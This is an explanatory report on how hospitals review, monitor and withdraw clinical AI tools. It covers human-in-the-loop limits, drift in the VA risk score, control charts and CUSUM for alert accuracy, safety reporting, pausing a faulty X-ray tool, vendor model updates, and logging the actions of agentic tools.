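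Hospitals have started adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, is asking which skills clinicians need to keep.

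Some skills may not be worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because hospitals must still treat patients when the software fails.

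A department can schedule regular sessions without AI and ask trainees to write down their own opinion before seeing the AI's output. Measuring the effect is harder, because the department would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. A large department could manage that, but it couldn't reliably detect the same fall in a single doctor's rate.

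### Whether a human in the loop makes a tool safe

Hospitals and regulators often describe an AI tool as safe because a clinician reviews its output, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Two physicians make a strong case for this in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), arguing that even a very accurate AI can't take responsibility for a treatment decision or weigh a patient's circumstances as a clinician must. But a clinician can be responsible for an error without being able to catch it.

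Clinicians review an AI tool's output best when they have independent evidence and enough time to use it. A Sepsis Watch nurse can read the patient's record, but a risk score on its own is harder to check than a marked scan. Missed cases are usually harder to catch than false alarms because no alert prompts anyone to review them.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 of the tool's responses linked to red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases. Human review may therefore protect patients from the 42 responses that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, while losing much of the benefit of the others.

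An older experiment had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those with only ordinary reference sources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored considerably higher than either group. This suggests that pairing a doctor with a good model doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both. It doesn't justify removing the doctor, because written cases leave out examining and talking with the patient.

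Time is the most common limit on clinicians' review of a tool's output. Suppose a tool drafts 500 results a day and 2% contain a serious error. A clinician who spends one minute on each result would need more than eight hours to look for ten errors. If the hospital allows two hours, the clinician has under 15 seconds per result and will probably approve most of them unread.

A hospital can measure how well review works by planting known errors, as suggested earlier for chest X-rays. If reviewers under normal time pressure find six of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 15% to 52%. Even at the top of that range, they would miss nearly half. The hospital would then need to give them more time, narrow the tool's use or add a second check that doesn't depend on the same reviewer.

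## Monitoring, safety reports and withdrawal

A clinician who reviews one output at a time may catch a wrong result but can't tell whether the tool has started missing more patients. To find out, someone has to keep reviewing many results together for as long as the hospital uses the tool.

### What to watch and who should act

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. It covers whether the system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who has to act if it changes and what that person will do. For a deterioration score, a plan might look like this:

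| What to watch | Example of a problem | How often | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Lactate results are missing for 30% of patients, up from 5% | Hourly, by software | The data engineer repairs the connection |
| Output rates | One ward gets twice its usual number of alerts | Daily | The data engineer checks the inputs, then asks the ward whether its patients are sicker |
| Accuracy | Fewer alerts are correct | Monthly | The data scientist and clinical lead look for the cause |
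| Subgroup results | The tool misses more patients who need an interpreter | Every six months | The data scientist reports the gap to the review committee |
| Overrides | Nurses dismiss 90% of alerts, up from 60% | Monthly | The clinical lead asks the nurses why |
| Patient outcomes | Emergency transfers to intensive care haven't fallen | Yearly | The committee decides whether to keep the tool |

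The measures in the first two rows give the earliest warning because they don't require waiting for patient outcomes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* shows how quickly output rates can change. The share of patients triggering a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A jump like this is a reason for the team to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the remaining patients may have been sicker.

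IHI, an American health care non-profit, reports that some organisations give each tool three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Each can spot problems the others would miss, but every measure still needs one person who has to act on it. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of American hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. With four groups responsible, each may assume another is dealing with a warning.

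For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, most of whom knew that models degrade. Nearly all the failures they described were found by chance or through occasional checks. One expert recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Any AI tool using those results would have been wrong too. Owens and colleagues also suggest that hospitals have a reason not to look for failures, because they aren't always liable for harm they didn't know about. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

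### How a national risk score drifted

Drift often starts outside the software, with changes in patients, data or practice. A well-documented case is the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates weekly for more than five million primary care patients. It estimates a veteran's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the version of the algorithm trained on 2016 data to the records of 7.2 million veterans and treated the top 10% of scores as high-risk, as several VA offices do.

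| | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of those veterans whom the score had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged veterans who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drift produced about 18,000 more false positives. Fewer veterans went into hospital or died, but the cut-off still flagged one in ten and the model caught the same share of patients as before. The drop in hospital admissions and deaths alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.4%, so it explains nearly all of the fall. A team that watched only the model's ability to rank patients would have missed the problem, because that measure stayed stable.

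Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, which changed 19 of the model's inputs, including office visits and hospital stays. But about two-thirds of the fall had appeared in scores from December 2019. The 90-day follow-up for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals, so something else probably contributed.

The right repair depends on the cause. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Neither looks like the obvious repair here. Recalibration adjusts the scores without changing how the model weighs its inputs, so patients normally stay in the same order and the same 10% would still be at the top. The VA could reduce false positives by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more of those who became ill.

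### Telling drift from chance

The share of correct alerts varies from month to month by chance. A control chart shows how much variation to expect, so the team can investigate when a result falls outside that range.

Suppose 30% of a tool's alerts are normally correct, and clinicians review 200 alerts a month. The monthly percentage will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Control charts usually set limits three standard deviations either side of the normal value, which here gives about 20% and 40%. If nothing has changed, the percentage will fall below the lower limit only about once in 1,000 months.

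Because the chart gives so few false alarms, it is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the true share of correct alerts falls to 25%, a typical month has 50 correct alerts instead of 60, but the chart flags a month only when there are 40 or fewer. That happens about once every 16 or 17 months.

| Rule | Alerts reviewed each month | Clinicians' time, at five minutes each | Average wait to detect a fall to 25% |
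|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 200 | 17 hours | 17 months |
| Three standard deviations | 400 | 33 hours | 5 months |
| Three standard deviations | 800 | 67 hours | 2 months |
| Two standard deviations | 200 | 17 hours | 3 months |
| Cumulative sum | 200 | 17 hours | 5 months |

Two-standard-deviation limits would wrongly signal a decline about once every three years for each measure, so a hospital tracking five measures on 20 tools would get nearly three false signals a month.

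A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small declines by adding up shortfalls from month to month. The team picks a reference point halfway between the normal and worrying results, which here is 55 correct alerts out of 200. Each month it adds 55 minus the number of correct alerts to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. It investigates once the total passes 20. After a fall to 25%, the first five months might look like this:

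| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts out of 200 | 54 | 46 | 52 | 49 | 51 |
| Shortfall from 55 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Running total | 1 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 23 |

None of these months comes near the control chart's limit of 40, but the running total passes 20 in the fifth month. With this setting, false alarms would be decades apart on average. The method works best for the kind of decline it was set up to find, while an ordinary control chart is a simpler way to catch a sudden collapse. A hospital can run both on the same reviews.

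Reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but not missed patients. In the deterioration example at the start, 10 of the 865 patients the tool didn't flag deteriorated, so a random sample of 200 unflagged patients would contain only two or three of them. It is more efficient to start from patients who deteriorated and check whether the tool had warned about them.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for statistical tests that need fewer reviewed cases. They also propose testing for changes in the data separately from declines in accuracy. This is useful because a hospital's patients can change without the tool becoming less accurate.

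### When a successful alert looks false

When staff prevent the event a tool predicted, as in the earlier cardiac arrest example, a correct alert looks false. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with an alert would deteriorate if nobody acted, and staff prevent half of these cases. The share of alerts that look correct on the control chart would then drop from 30% to 15%, well below the limit. If the developer retrained the model on these records, the model could learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

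*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses TREWS as an example, a sepsis warning system that estimates the chance that a patient will go into septic shock with standard care alone. Once staff give extra treatment because of a warning, nobody can observe whether the patient would have gone into septic shock without that treatment.

One remedy is to measure accuracy only in patients whom staff didn't treat, which Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) call a simple approach in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. But untreated patients are unlikely to be typical, because doctors will usually have treated the patients who looked worst.

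In the same research, Feng and colleagues tested a more careful version in simulations and on a risk model during the pandemic. The hospital compares patients with similar predicted risks instead of calculating one overall figure. For example, it could check whether about 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. This works if the hospital has recorded everything that influenced doctors' treatment decisions, or if any bias in whom they treat stays constant. A new sepsis campaign could break the second condition by making doctors treat more readily.

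Clinicians can also read the record up to the time of the alert, without seeing what happened next, and judge whether the patient needed attention. Treatment given afterwards can't affect their judgment. But the reviews take time, and two clinicians may disagree.

The most reliable comparison comes from withholding some alerts at random. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* contrasts such interventional data with routine data, which are easier to collect but have known biases. For the tool in this example, withholding 200 alerts would allow about 30 preventable deteriorations. That would be very hard to justify if staff believe the tool works. Withholding alerts is easier to defend when the benefit is in real doubt, especially if the hospital can only introduce the tool on a few wards at a time and chooses them at random.

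### Why safety reports miss AI errors

Charts show patterns across many patients, but hospitals also need reports of individual safety events, meaning acts, omissions or failures that harmed a patient or could have done so. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, examines why existing reporting systems often miss events involving AI.

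Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they seldom know that a hospital is using AI. A woman whose cancer diagnosis came late can complain about the delay, but is unlikely to know that software had moved her scan down the queue. Staff may not know either, particularly when the AI is built into a larger system. They may also blame a colleague for the software's mistake, or fail to recognise a consistent error as an error. Frequent software updates make it harder to connect an event with its cause.

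Joyce and colleagues recommend two teams for each tool. The deployment team runs the tool and includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology. Even a purchased tool needs a technical owner inside the hospital. The governance team approves the monitoring plan and oversees the deployment. Joyce and colleagues advise against having the same people on both teams if possible, because they would be checking their own work. If a small hospital doesn't have enough qualified people for two separate teams, a reviewer from another hospital could help.

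Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report form instead of creating a separate one. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical and model owners. The reviewer records the severity, the cause and what the owners should do for each event, including near misses. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. Duke also keeps a separate register of complaints about usability, fairness and workflow, which may reveal a problem before it harms anyone.

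A flag still depends on someone suspecting the software. A hospital could rely less on that suspicion by automatically listing in each safety report the AI tools that ran for the patient. The nurse would then describe what happened, and the reviewer would decide whether the software contributed.

The white paper is based on an expert workshop in September 2025 and individual calls with health systems and others. One of its authors works in the Duke Health programme it presents as an example. The paper is a good source of practical ideas but not evidence that they work, because it doesn't report how many AI events Duke has found or whether patients have become safer.

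Reporting beyond the hospital is also starting to develop. Taylor (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to AI errors. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body wants patients and staff to have "easy routes to raise concerns". *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) mentions its new investigation into software that listens to hospital consultations. Shared reports matter because a rare error may occur only once in each hospital and look like bad luck. Joyce and colleagues suggest that legal protection would make hospitals more willing to share reports.

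### From a report to a pause

In a hypothetical case, a hospital with no radiologist on site at night has bought software that catches 90% of collapsed lungs. At 2 a.m. a doctor sees no alert on a breathless man's X-ray and sends him home. Six hours later the man returns with a collapsed lung that is visible on the first X-ray.

1. **Report.** The nurse who receives him files a safety report and ticks the AI box. The nurse doesn't have to be sure that the software was at fault.
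2. **Escalation.** By 10 a.m. the patient safety team has contacted the tool's clinical and technical owners and a reviewer from the governance team. The man recovers, but he could have died, so they also inform the medical director.
3. **Pause.** Nobody knows the cause yet, so the clinical owner switches off the tool for all patients. Every screen shows that it is off, and radiologists working remotely read the night's chest X-rays under an arrangement the hospital made before launch.
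4. **Investigation.** The technical owner confirms that the software received the image and then compares the hospital's two X-ray machines. One of them got new image-processing software 12 weeks ago. Since then, the tool has caught four of nine collapsed lungs on that machine and nine of ten on the other. If it still caught 90%, a result as bad as four out of nine would happen less than once in 1,000 times.
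5. **Correction.** The hospital restarts the tool on the unaffected machine. It restores the other machine's old processing, and the tool then flags eight of the nine stored images. After running silently on that machine for four weeks with a normal alert rate, the tool goes back into use there.

The tool missed collapsed lungs in five other patients across both machines. The team also has to find these patients, make sure they got treatment and tell them what happened. It informs the company and, where the law requires it, the regulator, because other hospitals may have installed the same image-processing software.

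Counting alerts for each machine could have revealed the problem earlier. This machine normally produced about three alerts a week, or 36 in 12 weeks, but had produced only 14. A weekly chart would probably have shown the fall within a month or two. The fall would have been harder to see in the hospital's total, because the other machine was working normally.

Pausing a tool can be risky too, since staff may have come to depend on it. Joyce and colleagues therefore want the substitute workflow written before launch. The person on duty also needs the authority to switch to that workflow, because a hospital that requires a committee vote to turn off a tool may leave a dangerous one running over a weekend.

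If the hospital couldn't restore the old processing and the company couldn't adapt its software, the hospital would have to stop using the tool on that machine or withdraw it altogether. Before withdrawing a tool, the hospital should tell staff the date, confirm that the replacement process works and remove its output from every screen. It should keep the logs in case of a later claim and record the withdrawal in its AI inventory.

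Hospitals also withdraw tools that are safe but no longer worth keeping. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems are dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's software had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras for detecting falls at Renown. A yearly review of usage and outcomes should find such tools, which cost money and need security updates until they are withdrawn.

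### Unannounced updates and tools that act

The company behind a language model may update it without the hospital noticing, even if the hospital's own screens and instructions stay the same.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an update can change a tool's performance. The team tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of consultations into entries in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria for 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% after changes to the instructions and data format, then rose to about 95% in the version that used newer underlying models. An update could presumably make a tool worse just as suddenly.

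A contract or an authorised change plan can require notice of changes, but a hospital also needs a way to detect unannounced ones. It can run the same 100 cases through the tool every week and compare the results. Suppose the tool normally leaves out something important in two cases, and the hospital investigates when the number reaches six. If an update raised the omission rate to 8%, a single weekly run would have about an 80% chance of catching it. The hospital should also log the model version with each output and, if the vendor allows it, keep using the old version until the new one passes the same test.

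*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track drift and system stability, and that the organisations using a tool monitor its safety in clinical work. It says that relying on complaints and serious incidents alone is unlikely to be enough.

AI tools that can take actions need tighter limits. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, gives the example of referral software, which might read a letter, suggest a clinic, put the patient in a queue or update the record. Josephson treats these as different roles, and a hospital can permit some without permitting all.

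The hospital has to monitor what the tool does as well as what it writes. Suppose a tool sends 300 referrals a day and 1% go to the wrong clinic. If someone checks only once a week, about 15 patients could be in the wrong queue after five working days. Software could stop the tool whenever a clinic rejects an unusual number of referrals, and staff could check a random sample each day.

Switching off an AI tool that acts on its own doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. The hospital needs a log of each action, the information behind it and the patient affected, so staff can find and correct errors such as misdirected referrals. It also needs to cancel any pending actions. Actions that may be impossible to reverse in time, such as a message telling a patient to stop taking a medicine, should wait for a person's approval.

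### How many hospitals monitor, what it costs and whether it helps

In a 2024 survey, 58% of American hospitals using predictive AI said they monitored all or most of their models. Another 18% of hospitals in the survey didn't know whether they monitored theirs. In interviews, however, Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plans, even at large academic institutions. Both findings can be true, because a hospital that checks a model once a year can still report that it monitors it.

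Developers seem to plan for monitoring less often than hospitals report doing it. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, concludes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. The institute proposes software that estimates the uncertainty of a tool's output for each scan, which could warn the radiologist immediately, without needing a confirmed diagnosis.

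Staff time is probably the main cost. Reviewing 200 alerts a month at five minutes each takes 200 hours a year, so 20 tools would take 4,000 hours, the work of more than two full-time clinicians. The Hyperscribe team spent about $3,600 on computing to test each version, but its clinicians spent 919 hours preparing the scoring criteria and learning the process. A hospital could reuse such criteria for later versions but would need to add cases as practice changed.

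IHI warns that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, so hospitals have to prioritize. Software can count alerts and missing inputs for every tool at little cost, while clinicians focus their reviews on tools that could cause serious harm. Small hospitals can also pool results. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects outcomes for certain AI tools, reports back to each hospital and monitors for wider trends.

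No study described here shows that monitoring prevents harm to patients. The Hyperscribe study, which didn't measure harm, comes closest to showing an improvement. Over three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of clinicians' comments as the developers fixed problems. But the company that makes the tool led the study, there were only 107 comments, and clinicians may have stopped reporting familiar errors.

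Monitoring can also cause harm, for example if a false alarm leads a hospital to switch off a useful tool. A group of hospitals could test whether monitoring is worthwhile by introducing the same programme at different times, in random order. They could plant harmless faults, such as a test patient whose laboratory results stop arriving, and measure how long each hospital takes to notice. This would need far fewer patients than a study of deaths, but it would show only whether hospitals find problems sooner.
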